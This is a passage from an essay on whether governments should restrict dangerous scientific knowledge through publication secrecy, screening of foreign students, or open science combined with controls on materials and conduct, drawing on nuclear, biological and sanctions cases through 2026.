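### The argument in steps

Put together, these writers rely on three premises.

1. Publication is irreversible. A journal can release a withheld paper next year, but it cannot take back a published one.
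2. A published finding has many readers, and a single malicious one may be enough.
3. The person who made the finding cannot judge the risk alone.

If all three hold, someone other than the finder should have a say before publication, and when there is serious doubt, publication should wait.

The first premise is true of the information but not always of the consequences of withholding it. If a delayed paper would have led to a treatment, the deaths of patients in the meantime are also irreversible. The premise therefore favours secrecy only when the possible harm is far larger than the likely benefit, which is why defenders of this position confine it to weapons that could kill very large numbers of people.

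The second premise is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that 20,000 people have the skill to misuse a finding, and that each has a one in 100,000 chance of wanting to. The chance that at least one of them wants to is about 18%. With 200,000 such people it is about 86%, although the average person is no more dangerous than before. (These figures are invented, and they treat each person's intentions as independent.)

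The third premise draws on the "unilateralist's curse", a term Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg introduced in a 2016 paper. When several people can each take an action alone, and each decides by their own estimate of its value, the action happens if the most optimistic of them favours it. The more people there are, the more likely it is that one of them has overestimated the benefits, even if none of them is reckless or ill-intentioned.

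Suppose five laboratories independently make the same discovery, and each has an 80% chance of judging correctly whether publishing it would do more good than harm. The outcome depends heavily on the rule they follow:

| Rule | Chance that a harmful finding gets out | Chance that a beneficial finding gets out |
|---|---|---|
| Any laboratory may publish on its own | 67% | 99.97% |
| The majority decides | 6% | 94% |
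| All five must agree | 0.03% | 33% |

Under the first rule, a harmful finding stays secret only if all five laboratories judge correctly, and the chance of that is 0.8⁵, or 33%. Bostrom and colleagues concluded that people in this position should defer to the group to some degree, for example by holding a vote. The physicists of 1939 had no such arrangement, so the Paris group's decision to publish ended the attempt at secrecy. In 1979 the government had to restrain every newspaper in the country to keep the information secret, and it failed when one small paper published.

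The last row of the table counts against secrecy, because when each of several reviewers has a veto, they block two thirds of the findings they should let through. The curse is a good reason to share decisions, but it does not justify adding more and more people with a veto. The curse is also weaker in practice than in the table, because scientists who read the same papers and talk to each other tend to make the same mistakes.

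### Review before funding and before publication

Reviewing risky research is a milder form of the same idea. Someone other than the scientist considers the danger before a funder pays for the experiment or before a journal publishes the result, but the finding is not secret from the start.

Reviewing research before funding it has one large advantage in that no secret exists yet. Once the experiment is over, everyone in the laboratory knows the result, and an editor who rejects the paper cannot stop its authors from posting it online. But reviewers cannot assess a result that nobody expects. In 2001, Australian scientists looking for a way to control mouse populations reported that they had unintentionally made a mouse virus far more lethal. A reviewer reading their original proposal might well have seen nothing wrong with it.

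The United States built its controls in stages after a dispute over two influenza papers in 2011–12. Policies of 2012 and 2014 covered "dual use research of concern", life-science research that someone could readily misapply to do serious harm. A 2017 policy added review of work on enhanced pandemic pathogens, and a 2024 policy combined the three. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, gave the 2024 version an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024) in the *New York Times*.

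The 2024 policy never took effect as planned. It was due to start on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, but on 5 May President Trump signed an order to revise or replace it. The order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), covers "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a pathogen or toxin more harmful in ways that could seriously damage society. It directed agencies to suspend federal funding for such research in the United States and to end funding for it in "countries of concern" such as China. It also gave the White House science office 120 days to write a new policy.

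The *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes, if serious harm to society could follow. These outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily and recreating an extinct one. The policy applies to any biological agent, whereas earlier rules relied on lists of pathogens. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, presents it as the first explicit prohibition of its kind in its *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

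Borderline projects go through several reviews. Scientists must state in writing whether their proposal might fall under the ban. If it might, they and a committee at their own institution analyse the risks and benefits before they apply. If an agency then wants to fund the project, a single national review body examines it and makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. If funded work later falls under the ban, the scientists must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Scientists who break the rules, and their institutions, can lose their current federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

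The policy requires reviewers to consider harms that include "an information hazard". A reviewer could therefore object to an experiment because its result would be dangerous to know, even if the laboratory were perfectly safe. In this respect the policy adopts part of the case for secrecy, but it is much weaker on publication. Journals "should consider" setting up review procedures for papers on such research, but they are not required to. A project's safety plan may require its scientists to warn a journal before they submit a manuscript.

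The policy also has large gaps. It mostly exempts purely computational research and defers to other rules on limiting the biological data used to train AI models. Laboratories that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow it. The 2025 order called for a strategy on privately funded research within 180 days, but the 2026 policy still leaves the subject to a working group.

Putting the policy into practice has also been slow. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, kept all flagged projects on hold until the agency had set its own requirements. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report, put the number of projects on hold at 40, about half of them related to tuberculosis. The policy set deadlines in October 2026 for the national review body and in November for guidance to universities. In August NIH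 also proposed new biosafety rules for all biohazards, with comments due by 19 October. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees* notes that a separate federal policy now covers the screening of DNA orders, but only for federal grantees.

Some supporters of tighter control dislike the resulting policy. A scientist can agree that some findings are too dangerous to publish and still doubt that this policy picks out the right ones. Lipsitch said that agencies could apply it in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall, one of Lewis's co-authors on information hazards, told reporters that the policy's purpose was to chill all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2026)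 warned that the policy's broad categories would hinder the response to outbreaks.

### Hidden errors and free advertising

Critics object that secrecy hides mistakes and keeps defences from the people who need them. In 2013 scientists at the California Department of Public Health reported a new type of botulinum toxin. They withheld its genetic sequence because they believed that no existing antitoxin worked against it. Two years later the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that an existing antitoxin did work. The danger was much smaller than the California scientists had thought, but only work by other laboratories revealed this. Secrecy can also protect legal errors. When Warren refused to lift the injunction against *The Progressive*, the opinion was classified, so the defendants could not read the reasoning they had to appeal.

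Lewis and colleagues partly answer this objection by suggesting that a dangerous result be shared with a small group of defenders instead of locked away. Defenders would probably have caught the botulinum mistake sooner this way. The approach works less well when nobody knows in advance who will spot the error or invent the countermeasure. The objection to secrecy is therefore stronger in biology, where many laboratories contribute to vaccines and treatments, than it was for the hydrogen bomb. Publishing the bomb's design would have done little to help anyone defend against it.

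A second objection is that suppressing a finding can advertise it. *The Progressive* had a modest readership, and without the lawsuit most people would never have heard of Morland's article. By suing, the government revealed that Morland had got something important right, and Bethe's affidavit confirmed it. Reporters and amateurs then went looking for the same secret. The defendants argued that articles in the *Milwaukee Sentinel* carried special authority because they had appeared in the context of the case. A halt in publication can also give a secret away. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed the reason and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

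Defenders of secrecy can accept most of this, since Bostrom's own list includes attention hazards. Their best reply is that controls should come early and without publicity. A funder that turns down a proposal in private draws far less attention than a government that sues a magazine. Rules for whole categories of research also reveal less than a ban on one paper, because an outsider cannot tell which project caused the concern. But broad categories restrict more harmless research, which is ASM's complaint about the 2026 policy.

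## The case for screening who is taught

Restricting publication does not control skills that nobody has written down. Supporters of screening argue that a weapons programme needs people who can make the equipment work, that such people learn mostly from other people, and that universities, unlike publishers, can refuse access to particular individuals. Screening also changes only who receives the training, not what anyone teaches or publishes, so in principle it leaves science open to nearly everyone.

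### Trained abroad, employed at home

Carrigan (2007) made this argument about nuclear weapons in *Learning to build the bomb*, an opinion article for the magazine *Physics Today*. She began by asking who was working on the nuclear weapons programmes that Libya, North Korea and Pakistan were all building. Western governments had feared a mass departure of Soviet weapons scientists, which the Nunn-Lugar programme tried to prevent, but no such departure happened.

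Carrigan argued that states that succeeded in building nuclear weapons, or made real progress, relied almost always on their own citizens and rarely hired foreigners for important work. They educated scientists at home, sent some of them to foreign nuclear laboratories in the programme's early years, often under the guise of civilian energy, and then brought them back. Carrigan saw this pattern in nearly every case from Britain, France and China in the 1950s to Pakistan, India, Iraq and Iran, and treated South Africa as the textbook example. She thought governments were wrong to focus on weapons scientists leaving Russia while Russia trained hundreds of Iranians at its reactor sites.

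Foreign training is valuable because tacit knowledge passes best in person. Iran's engineers had plenty of written information about centrifuges, but many of their machines destroyed themselves until the engineers worked out that technicians were skipping a simple precaution during assembly. An experienced colleague could have told them on the first day. But the example supports screening less than it seems to, because by Carrigan's own account the Iranians found the fault themselves, after losing some centrifuges and probably a few weeks. If most gaps in tacit knowledge are like that one, denying a state foreign training slows it down only a little.

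Carrigan's proposals were fairly mild. She wanted governments to take the spread of expertise as seriously as the spread of materials, and to bring more countries into export controls that cover knowledge. She also wanted them to tell the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, who was going where to train. Inspectors would use this information as a clue to what a government was planning, and the measure would not stop anyone from studying. She doubted that anyone could stop the spread of nuclear knowledge altogether.

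### "Where should one stop?"

Shariati (2008), writing from Alzahra University in Tehran, replied in *Constraining potential bomb builders* that Carrigan's reasoning had no clear stopping point and would close off most of science. Chemical and biological weapons are dangerous too, he argued, so governments would have to restrict chemistry, chemical engineering, pharmacy, biology and mechanics as well as nuclear physics. They would also have to restrict number theory and software engineering, which help people break codes and hack into computers.

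He also denied that tacit knowledge stays separate from written knowledge. Once Carrigan had described the missing precaution in a magazine, anyone could read about it. A government that wanted to control such knowledge would therefore have to censor publications as well as watch teachers. The result would be a "knowledge nonproliferation treaty", under which one group decides who else may have its knowledge. Shariati called this "scientific apartheid" and predicted that the excluded would resort to "dirty tricks". He thought it would fail anyway, because scientists in developing countries know enough to rediscover what others withhold. He preferred to reduce the motive for building weapons. In his view, South Africa gave up its weapons when its conflicts with its neighbours and its own people had eased.

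Some of this criticism doesn't apply to Carrigan, who asked for export controls and better reporting and never proposed closing whole disciplines. A government can screen reactor engineers without screening number theorists. People can write down some tacit knowledge, but that doesn't mean they can write down all of it. Shariati was right, though, that lists of sensitive subjects tend to grow, as the Security Council's resolutions show.

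### What the Security Council asked for

The Security Council first included teaching in its sanctions on Iran in December 2006, in Resolution 1737, which is reprinted in the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Sanctions on Iran for Failure to Halt Uranium Enrichment* (2006). In 2016 it imposed stricter measures on North Korea in Resolution 2270, reprinted in the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Fresh Sanctions on Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2016), and widened them that November in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2321 (2016)* (2016).

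| | Iran: Resolution 1737 | North Korea: Resolutions 2270 and 2321 |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | "Calls upon all States to exercise vigilance and prevent" | "Decides that all Member States shall prevent" |
| Who may not receive the teaching | Iranian nationals | North Korean nationals |
| Test for a subject | It "would contribute" to sensitive nuclear work and delivery systems | It "could contribute" to sensitive nuclear work or delivery systems |
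| Subjects named | None | In 2270: advanced physics, advanced computer simulation, geospatial navigation, and nuclear, aerospace and aeronautical engineering. In 2321: advanced materials science and four more branches of engineering |
| Scientific cooperation | No general suspension | Suspended with anyone North Korea officially sponsors, with exceptions |

When the Council "decides" something in this resolution, it binds every state, as with Resolution 1540, whereas "calls upon" is ordinarily a strong request. The diplomats chose the softer wording on purpose. Kerr reports in *UN Security Council Sanctions Iran* that an October 2006 draft prohibited the teaching outright, and that the final resolution was a compromise made mainly to accommodate Russia and China.

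Resolution 1737 also contained a binding but narrower rule on training. Paragraph 6 obliged states to prevent any training related to making or using the nuclear and missile items that the resolution banned. This covered showing an Iranian engineer how to build a listed centrifuge part, but not a degree in nuclear physics, which fell under the request. States had to report to a committee on what they had done about both the rule and the request.

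The change from "would" to "could" also widens the North Korean ban considerably, because almost any branch of engineering might contribute to a missile programme, while few subjects certainly would. The suspension of scientific cooperation is broader still, though it exempts medical exchanges. A Council committee has to clear each activity in nuclear science, aerospace and advanced manufacturing. In every other field, the host country can clear an activity itself if it notifies the committee first.

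The teaching clauses in all three resolutions concern nuclear weapons and the missiles that carry them. None mentions biology, where skill is a larger part of the difficulty of making a weapon. The suspension of cooperation would apply to a North Korean virologist with official sponsorship, but the ban on teaching would not clearly apply.

The Council lifted the Iranian measures after the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its programme. In 2025 France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered their return, citing Iran's violations of the deal (Davenport, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, 2025). They used "snapback", a mechanism in Resolution 2231 that no member can veto. Only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted on 19 September to keep the deal's terms in place, and Resolution 1737 took effect again on the night of 27–28 September.

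China, Iran and Russia deny that three European governments restored UN sanctions on Iran. In *Letter dated 18 October 2025*, Fu, Iravani and Polyanskiy (2025) called the move "legally and procedurally flawed", arguing that the three governments had stopped keeping their side of the nuclear deal and had not completed its dispute procedure. They hold that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, ending the Security Council's consideration of Iran's nuclear programme. The Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) treats the sanctions as in force, but no independent body is monitoring them. The Council never approved the members of the expert panel meant to do so, and Russia and China vetoed the panel's renewal on 17 September 2026. Massoud's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that the United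 States was looking for a replacement two weeks later.

This leaves a large gap in the policy Carrigan wanted. In 2007 she named Russia as the country where Iran most often sent its people for nuclear training, and Russia now denies that the request to prevent such training exists.

### How Britain screens researchers

The United Kingdom screens people individually through the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), which the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office runs. Postgraduate students and researchers from abroad may need ATAS clearance before they can apply for a visa, depending on their nationality and subject. The scheme covers a wide range of subjects that could help someone develop weapons of mass destruction, the means to deliver them, or advanced conventional military technology. Wendy Chamberlain, the Liberal Democrat MP whose constituency includes the University of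 St Andrews, gave molecular medicine, new packaging materials and artificial intelligence as examples in a debate that appears in Parallel Parliament's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme* (2026).

Applicants answer a questionnaire, and officials decide, with scientific advice, whether to clear them. The Foreign Office told Times Higher Education that it rejected about 3% of applications in 2024, and that applications had doubled since 2020 to nearly 40,000 a year (*‘Serious failings’ in UK security checks on researchers*, 2026). At that volume, a 3% rate means roughly 1,200 refusals a year.

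In November 2025 an MP asked the government for the longest wait of the previous 12 months. The minister did not give it, but said that the Foreign Office had received 33,945 applications between 1 January and 13 November, that 670 had taken more than 30 working days, and that officials had processed 98% of the past year's applications within that time (Parallel Parliament, *Academic Technology Approval Scheme*, 2025).

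Chamberlain called the debate of 13 January 2026 mainly on behalf of people in the other 2%. She knew of students and academics who had waited up to six months. A late clearance does more harm than the number of days suggests because it holds up later steps. St Andrews will not make a formal offer until ATAS clears the applicant, the applicant cannot seek a visa without that offer, and a research grant often has a fixed start date. The Russell Group, which represents large research universities, told her that some applicants had gone to other countries instead and that companies had pulled out of joint projects. At St Andrews, the checks affected the start dates of about a tenth of the students who needed clearance.

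Chamberlain also complained that nobody could find out what was happening to an application. Students, universities and MPs all have to send enquiries to the same email address. When her office rang the Foreign Office helpline, the person who answered did not know what ATAS was and suggested the Home Office, whose officials cannot see the status of a check. A Syrian academic's father died while the academic was waiting for clearance to renew a visa. Leaving the country would have meant starting both applications again, so the academic missed the funeral. Chamberlain acknowledged that officials finished that check within the normal six weeks. A rule that let applicants travel for a bereavement would have helped more than a faster service.

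Other critics think the scheme is too lenient. The Henry Jackson Society, a London think-tank, counted 852 researchers in seven especially sensitive subjects at British universities who had ties to Chinese universities on an Australian list of institutions with defence links. It accused none of them of wrongdoing, but complained that the Foreign Office did not interview applicants about their answers or ask whether they had military ties or had agreed to share information with their home governments. Those questions seem right if the worry is that a foreign state has sent the student, although that state could also coach the student to lie.

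### The Dutch ban and the courts

The Netherlands began with a much cruder rule. In early 2007 a Dutch foreign ministry official discussed Iranian students with the American embassy in The Hague, according to a secret embassy report described in Slegers's *How to keep out foreign researchers?*, a history for the Dutch investigative programme Argos. The official said it was easy to refuse a visa to an Iranian who wanted to study nuclear physics, but "more of a stretch" with biology, chemistry or higher mathematics, where judges were more likely to overturn a refusal. The intelligence services also lacked the staff to follow Iranian students after they arrived.

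Two months later the foreign and education ministers wrote to universities asking for "great restraint" in admitting Iranians. They had no legal basis yet for a ban, but the University of Twente and Eindhoven University of Technology stopped admitting Iranian students altogether. Twente reasoned that it could not keep them out of open lectures. In 2008 a formal rule barred Iranian nationals from the reactor sites at Petten and Delft, and from sensitive courses unless the intelligence services had cleared them.

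An undergraduate, a graduate student and a professor, all Dutch-Iranian dual nationals, took the state to court. A district court ruled in 2010 that the ban discriminated by nationality, an appeal court agreed, and the Supreme Court upheld the ruling in December 2012. According to DutchNews.nl's *Ban on Iranian students is discriminatory, says supreme court*, the government had argued that it could not carry out the UN sanctions without treating Iranians differently. The court was not convinced, because other countries had done so.

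The government's defence also raised the question of which law comes first, because the UN Charter gives obligations under it priority over those under other treaties. *The Thin Line Between Deference and Indifference* (Busstra, 2014) explains that the Supreme Court nonetheless let Dutch judges review whether measures implementing Security Council resolutions are compatible with fundamental rights. Busstra, who worked at the Dutch foreign ministry, thought the court had followed earlier European rulings too readily and should have done its own reasoning. In any case, the Council had asked states to "prevent" certain teaching without telling them how, so the Dutch government had chosen the nationality rule itself.

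### Screening without a ban

In March 2019 the Dutch foreign minister, Stef Blok, announced on television that the Netherlands would immediately start screening Iranian students and scientists in sensitive fields. This time the government was worried about ballistic missiles. Lawyers reminded Blok of the 2012 ruling, and he answered that officials would screen everyone in those fields, whatever their nationality, for involvement in Iran's missile programme.

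Again the announcement came before the legal basis. Blok's ministry settled on a 2012 EU sanctions regulation that prohibits "technical assistance" with missile technology for use in Iran. Lawmakers had written it with exports of goods in mind, but the ministry reasoned that a university gives technical assistance if a student learns about missiles there and takes the knowledge home. In the summer of 2019 the European Commission replied that higher education and applied research "could fall under the notion of 'technical assistance'". It left national authorities to judge each case, so they could apply the trade sanction to university admissions.

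Officials then toured the universities with the 81-page control list of the Missile Technology Control Regime to pick out risky research groups. Some choices were easy to defend, and several group leaders in aerospace engineering agreed that their work could in theory serve a weapon. Other choices were puzzling. Ton van den Boogaard's group at Twente simulates how machines press sheets of material into shape, which is mainly useful for making products such as cars. Antonis Vakis, who studies friction and wear at Groningen, was working on a device for generating renewable energy at sea. Vakis got no reply to letters asking the education ministry to take the group off the list of risky groups.

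Iranian researchers waited more than nine months to learn whether they could stay. Some lost their posts because universities would not renew their contracts while the outcome was uncertain. Research leaders at Delft, Twente and Eindhoven said they would no longer hire Iranians, since they could not hold a vacancy open for most of a year. Slegers concludes that a policy Blok had promised would be "non-discriminatory" ended up excluding people by nationality. Blok had also said that the intelligence services had given no reason for concern at that moment, which makes the hurry hard to justify.

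A second measure in 2020 extended the harm beyond missile research. The foreign ministry warned universities not to work with nine Iranian institutions under EU sanctions, including a military university but also Sharif University, one of Iran's best. Twente and Eindhoven went further and rejected anyone who had ever studied at one of the nine. In summer 2021, Twente dropped that rule for people who had no continuing ties to those institutions and were not doing research with military applications.

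The current rules don't mention nationality. The Government of the Netherlands requires master's students, doctoral candidates, researchers and visiting scholars to get an exemption from what it calls the knowledge embargo before joining certain groups at a handful of universities. The list includes reactor physics and re-entry technology at Delft, and several student rocket clubs. Van den Boogaard's field, non-linear solid mechanics, is still on the list.

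The embargo rests on four sanctions orders, which concern North Korea, Iran, Russia's war in Ukraine and Belarus, so the government cannot use it to screen researchers for links to China. To fill that gap, the government planned a broader law under which it would screen students and researchers from outside the EU before they joined any sensitive field. Officials were still drafting the law when Slegers wrote, during Robbert Dijkgraaf's term as education minister, which ended in 2024. In December 2026 the government's guidance on the embargo still cited only the four sanctions orders.

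### Can screening predict misuse?

An official who screens a student is guessing what that person will do years later, or what a government will tell them to do. The official can check some relevant facts, such as who is paying the fees, where the applicant last worked and whether a contract requires them to return home to a particular employer. Intentions are much harder to judge. The South Africans in Carrigan's example learned mostly peaceful technology, and their government later used it to make weapons. An honest student who planned only a career in nuclear power would have passed any interview.

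The numbers are also against the official, because very few applicants are dangerous. Suppose that 40,000 people apply in a year and that 40 of them would later use their training in a weapons programme. Suppose too that the screening is good: it catches 32 of the 40 and wrongly refuses only 3% of the rest. Officials would then refuse about 1,230 people, and roughly one in 38 of them would have been a real threat. (These figures are invented, apart from the number of applicants, which is close to the British one.)

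Keeping 32 people out of weapons programmes might still be worth disappointing 1,200 applicants, particularly if most of them can study something similar instead. But nobody can tell from a refusal rate whether a real scheme performs this well, because refusing 3% of applicants at random would produce the same rate. Officials never see what refused applicants would have done with the training, and they rarely hear what accepted applicants did with it.

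Screening therefore makes most sense where the field is narrow and a foreign government's involvement is visible. A scientist sponsored by a missile ministry to study re-entry technology is an easy case. Danny Pronk, a weapons expert interviewed by Slegers, thought that research could be shown to have a use in weapons in only a handful of narrow fields. The longer the list of screened subjects, the more officials must guess about the person.

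### Can it avoid becoming a nationality ban?

Nationality is the easiest clue to use when officials have little other information. The UN resolutions refer to Iranian and North Korean nationals, and both the American rules on deemed exports and the Norwegian export rules depend partly on citizenship. Nationality is also relevant if the danger is that a government will call its graduates home to work on a weapon, because it indicates which government could do so.

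Nationality is a poor guide to who might work for a weapons programme, though. The claimants in the Dutch case were Dutch as well as Iranian citizens, and one was already a professor in the Netherlands. Someone who has fled a government is among the people least likely to work for it, but often still holds its passport. A weapons programme can also recruit people of other nationalities, whom a nationality rule would miss.

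Removing nationality from the text of the rule, as the Dutch did, answers the legal objection but not the practical one. The main barrier for Iranians after 2019 was the long wait, which no court had to approve and no applicant could easily appeal. Such waits can be avoided. The British scheme decides nearly all of its much larger caseload within six weeks, although partly by exempting some nationalities from the check.

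The Dutch system also made it unclear who was responsible. At Delft the ministry granted or refused the exemption, but other universities at first received only non-binding advice and had to decide themselves. Frederik Voute, a non-proliferation expert, told Slegers that the authority doing the screening should also make the decision, because university staff may not be qualified to. A university that bears the risk without seeing the intelligence has a strong reason to refuse.

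A fairer scheme would screen everyone who joins a short list of research groups, including citizens, and require the government to decide each case by a deadline. It would cost more per dangerous applicant found, since most of the people checked would be locals whom nobody suspects. The government would also need to publish waiting times and refusal rates for each nationality. If Iranians wait nine months for an answer and Canadians wait two weeks, research groups will hire the Canadians even though the rule treats both alike.

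## The case for open science and control of materials and conduct

People who hold the third position think governments should rarely use secrecy or screening to restrict who may learn something. In their view, officials should formally classify a finding if they have a good reason to keep it secret, and otherwise leave it unrestricted. Governments should put most of their effort into controlling the materials and equipment that weapons require, and into punishing people who make weapons or knowingly help others to.

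### The Corson report

The best-known American statement of this view is the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), usually called the Corson report. It came out when the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet Union was using American science to arm itself. Lawrence Brady, an assistant secretary of commerce, had compared Soviet intelligence to "a gigantic vacuum cleaner". According to the National Academies, the government had insisted that scientists withdraw papers from international meetings at short notice and asked universities to help enforce limits on foreign students' movements.

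The Defense Department helped pay for the study. Dale Corson, a nuclear physicist and former president of Cornell University, chaired its panel of 19. The members included a former under secretary of defense and a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes. Intelligence officials gave the panel secret briefings.

The panel agreed that the Soviet Union was acquiring American technology and that some of the losses had damaged national security. But among the serious losses it examined, it found no documented case that resulted directly from open scientific communication. Other routes, including legal equipment purchases, espionage and illegal trade, had done more harm. Because the panel had seen the intelligence, this finding is hard to dismiss as academics defending their own interests. However, the finding concerns only the Soviet Union. The panel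 noted that Soviet weapons designers were conservative and that secrecy cut them off from the Soviet scientists who best understood Western research, a problem that a small group planning a biological attack would not have.

The panel did not want to leave everything open. It worried about know-how, especially manufacturing "recipes", which foreign visitors could pick up by working alongside an American team for a long time. It proposed restricting university research only if the technology met four tests:

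1. It is developing rapidly, and little time passes between the basic science and its application.
2. It has direct military uses, or it is dual-use and involves production techniques.
3. Acquiring it would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
4. The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

Some research would meet all four tests without deserving classification. For these few cases, the National Academies proposed that the government could bar citizens of named countries from taking part in projects it funded. Officials could also have 60 days to request changes to a manuscript, but the university would still decide whether to publish.

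### Classified or unrestricted

President Reagan adopted a simpler rule three years later. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), better known as National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), underlies the fundamental research exclusion in US export rules. Its central rule is that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted." If national security requires control, the government must use classification. Each agency must decide whether to classify a project before awarding the grant, and must review its grants periodically afterwards. A scientist who does not want to do secret work can therefore usually turn it down in advance.

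The directive dropped the panel's middle category but added an exception. It forbids restrictions on unclassified, federally funded fundamental research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". Those statutes include export control law, so officials could still restrict unclassified research by rewriting the export regulations. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned soon afterwards that the directive left the administration a loophole.

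NSDD-189 is also only a presidential policy, which a later president can replace. After the attacks of September 2001, the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, confirmed that it would stay in force, but only "in the interim", while the administration reviewed its export controls (Rice 2001, *Condoleezza Rice Letter on NSDD-189*). Early in 2002 the Defense Department proposed requiring researchers to get its approval before discussing or publishing any unclassified work it had sponsored, but it withdrew the plan after scientists objected. By 2010 the department's position had changed. The Federation of American Scientists (2010) reported a memo in which Ashton Carter, a senior defence official, wrote that the department would not restrict unclassified fundamental research.

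The 2026 ban on funding high-risk pathogen research fits poorly with the directive because it can force scientists to stop unclassified work that the government is already funding. Officials could reply that the government may choose which research it funds.

### Biology after the anthrax letters

After anthrax letters killed five people in the United States in autumn 2001, some officials and commentators proposed broad controls on publishing biological research. The National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004) examined the idea by comparing biology with two fields that already had such controls.

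| | Nuclear weapons | Cryptography | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| What misuse takes besides knowledge | Plutonium or enriched uranium, and the skill to build a device | Pencil and paper, or an ordinary computer | A working laboratory, which many institutions have |
| Civilian uses | Governments keep them apart from weapons work | Growing fast | Most of the field |
| Number of people or papers | A small group with security clearances | About 20 papers a year in the leading journal and 125 at conferences | 6,000 papers a year in the American Society for Microbiology's journals alone |
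| Experience with security agencies | Long | Long | Little |

Cryptography offered a more appealing model, but the committee doubted that anyone could run a similar system for the thousands of journals in the life sciences. The government had tried to make cryptographers submit their papers to the NSA, but settled for an informal arrangement in which many do so voluntarily.

In 2002 the American Society for Microbiology's journals received 13,929 manuscripts, gave 313 special screening and sent only two to the full publication board, which suggests that light screening is practical. But the journals mainly screened papers about listed pathogens, so they could easily have passed the Australian mousepox paper, which was about a virus of mice.

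The committee concluded that mandatory controls on biological information would bring "little likely gain in genuine security". It particularly criticized labelling research "sensitive" without classifying it, because nobody could say what the word covered. In a law for the 2000 budget year, Congress set civil penalties for disclosing "sensitive" information from Department of Energy laboratories. The department's general counsel decided the restriction was unenforceable because neither the Atomic Energy Act nor the department's regulations defined the term.

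The committee agreed with the milder supporters of secrecy that some oversight was needed. It recommended that biosafety committees at research institutions review certain kinds of experiment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns* (2006).

### Security by accomplishment

The Corson panel contrasted "security through secrecy" with "security by accomplishment", the idea that a country protects itself best by staying ahead of its rivals. The National Academies gave the transistor as an example. Free discussion of transistors in the early 1950s stimulated American electronics and computing, which gave the country a lead in both military and civilian equipment. The argument makes sense for two states in a technological race, but it is less reassuring about terrorists, who could misuse American research in biology without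 surpassing it.

Openness also helps expose errors like the Californian scientists' mistake about their toxin. Cryptographers rely on this when they design codes. They publish the method and keep only the key secret, so that others can attack the method and report its flaws.

For weapons of mass destruction, the most important argument is that openness speeds up defence. The 2004 committee pointed out that major universities ban classified research on campus, so classifying biology would exclude the graduate students and young researchers who do much of the work. It also feared that vague restrictions would drive good scientists away from infectious disease research, and a country needs them to develop vaccines and treatments. The committee predicted these losses but did not measure them.

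### Punishing intent

A government that leaves knowledge free can still punish people who pass it on for a violent purpose. In the United States it does so under section 842(p) of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. The section covers anyone who teaches or demonstrates how to make or use an explosive or a weapon of mass destruction, or who distributes information about it. Doing so is a crime in two situations:

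- The person intends the information to be used for a federal crime of violence. Prosecutors do not have to identify a particular recipient.
- The person gives the information to someone while knowing that the recipient intends to use it for such a crime.

A chemistry lecturer who doesn't know that a student is planning an attack is therefore not guilty of this offence, but one who knows about the plan and teaches the student how to make the weapon is guilty and could go to prison for up to 20 years.

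Somebody posted a recipe for a similar bomb on the internet within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003). Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a ban that year, but Congress did not enact one until 1999, partly because of concerns about free speech. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court had held that a state may punish people for advocating crime only if they mean to cause imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. The Justice Department argued that *Brandenburg* should not protect someone who trains others for a crime, because such training is much like aiding and abetting. Lower courts have reasoned similarly when someone knowingly gave instructions for a specific offence.

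In Britain, section 54 of the Terrorism Act, *Weapons training* (2000), makes it a crime to give or receive instruction in making or using chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Prosecutors do not have to prove a terrorist purpose at the outset, but a defendant can argue that the purpose was not terrorist. According to the official notes to the Act, *Sections 54–55* (2000), this defence places only an "evidential burden" on the defendant, who must point to some evidence of an innocent purpose. Prosecutors must then disprove that purpose. Someone who posts instructions online and refuses to explain why is therefore easier to convict in Britain than in the United States.

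Neither law is aimed at scientists who publish dangerous findings in good faith, although supporters of secrecy worry most about them. Both also rely on deterrence, because the police may learn of the teaching only after the student has acted on it.

### Screening DNA orders

Another control applies when someone tries to turn information into a physical thing. Biologists often send a DNA sequence, the order of the letters in the genetic code, to a specialist company, which makes the molecule and ships it. In 2002, scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook announced that they had assembled working poliovirus from genetic material bought by mail order. A company that screens its orders checks both the sequence and the customer before shipping. Supporters of open science like this control because anyone can still read and discuss the sequence.

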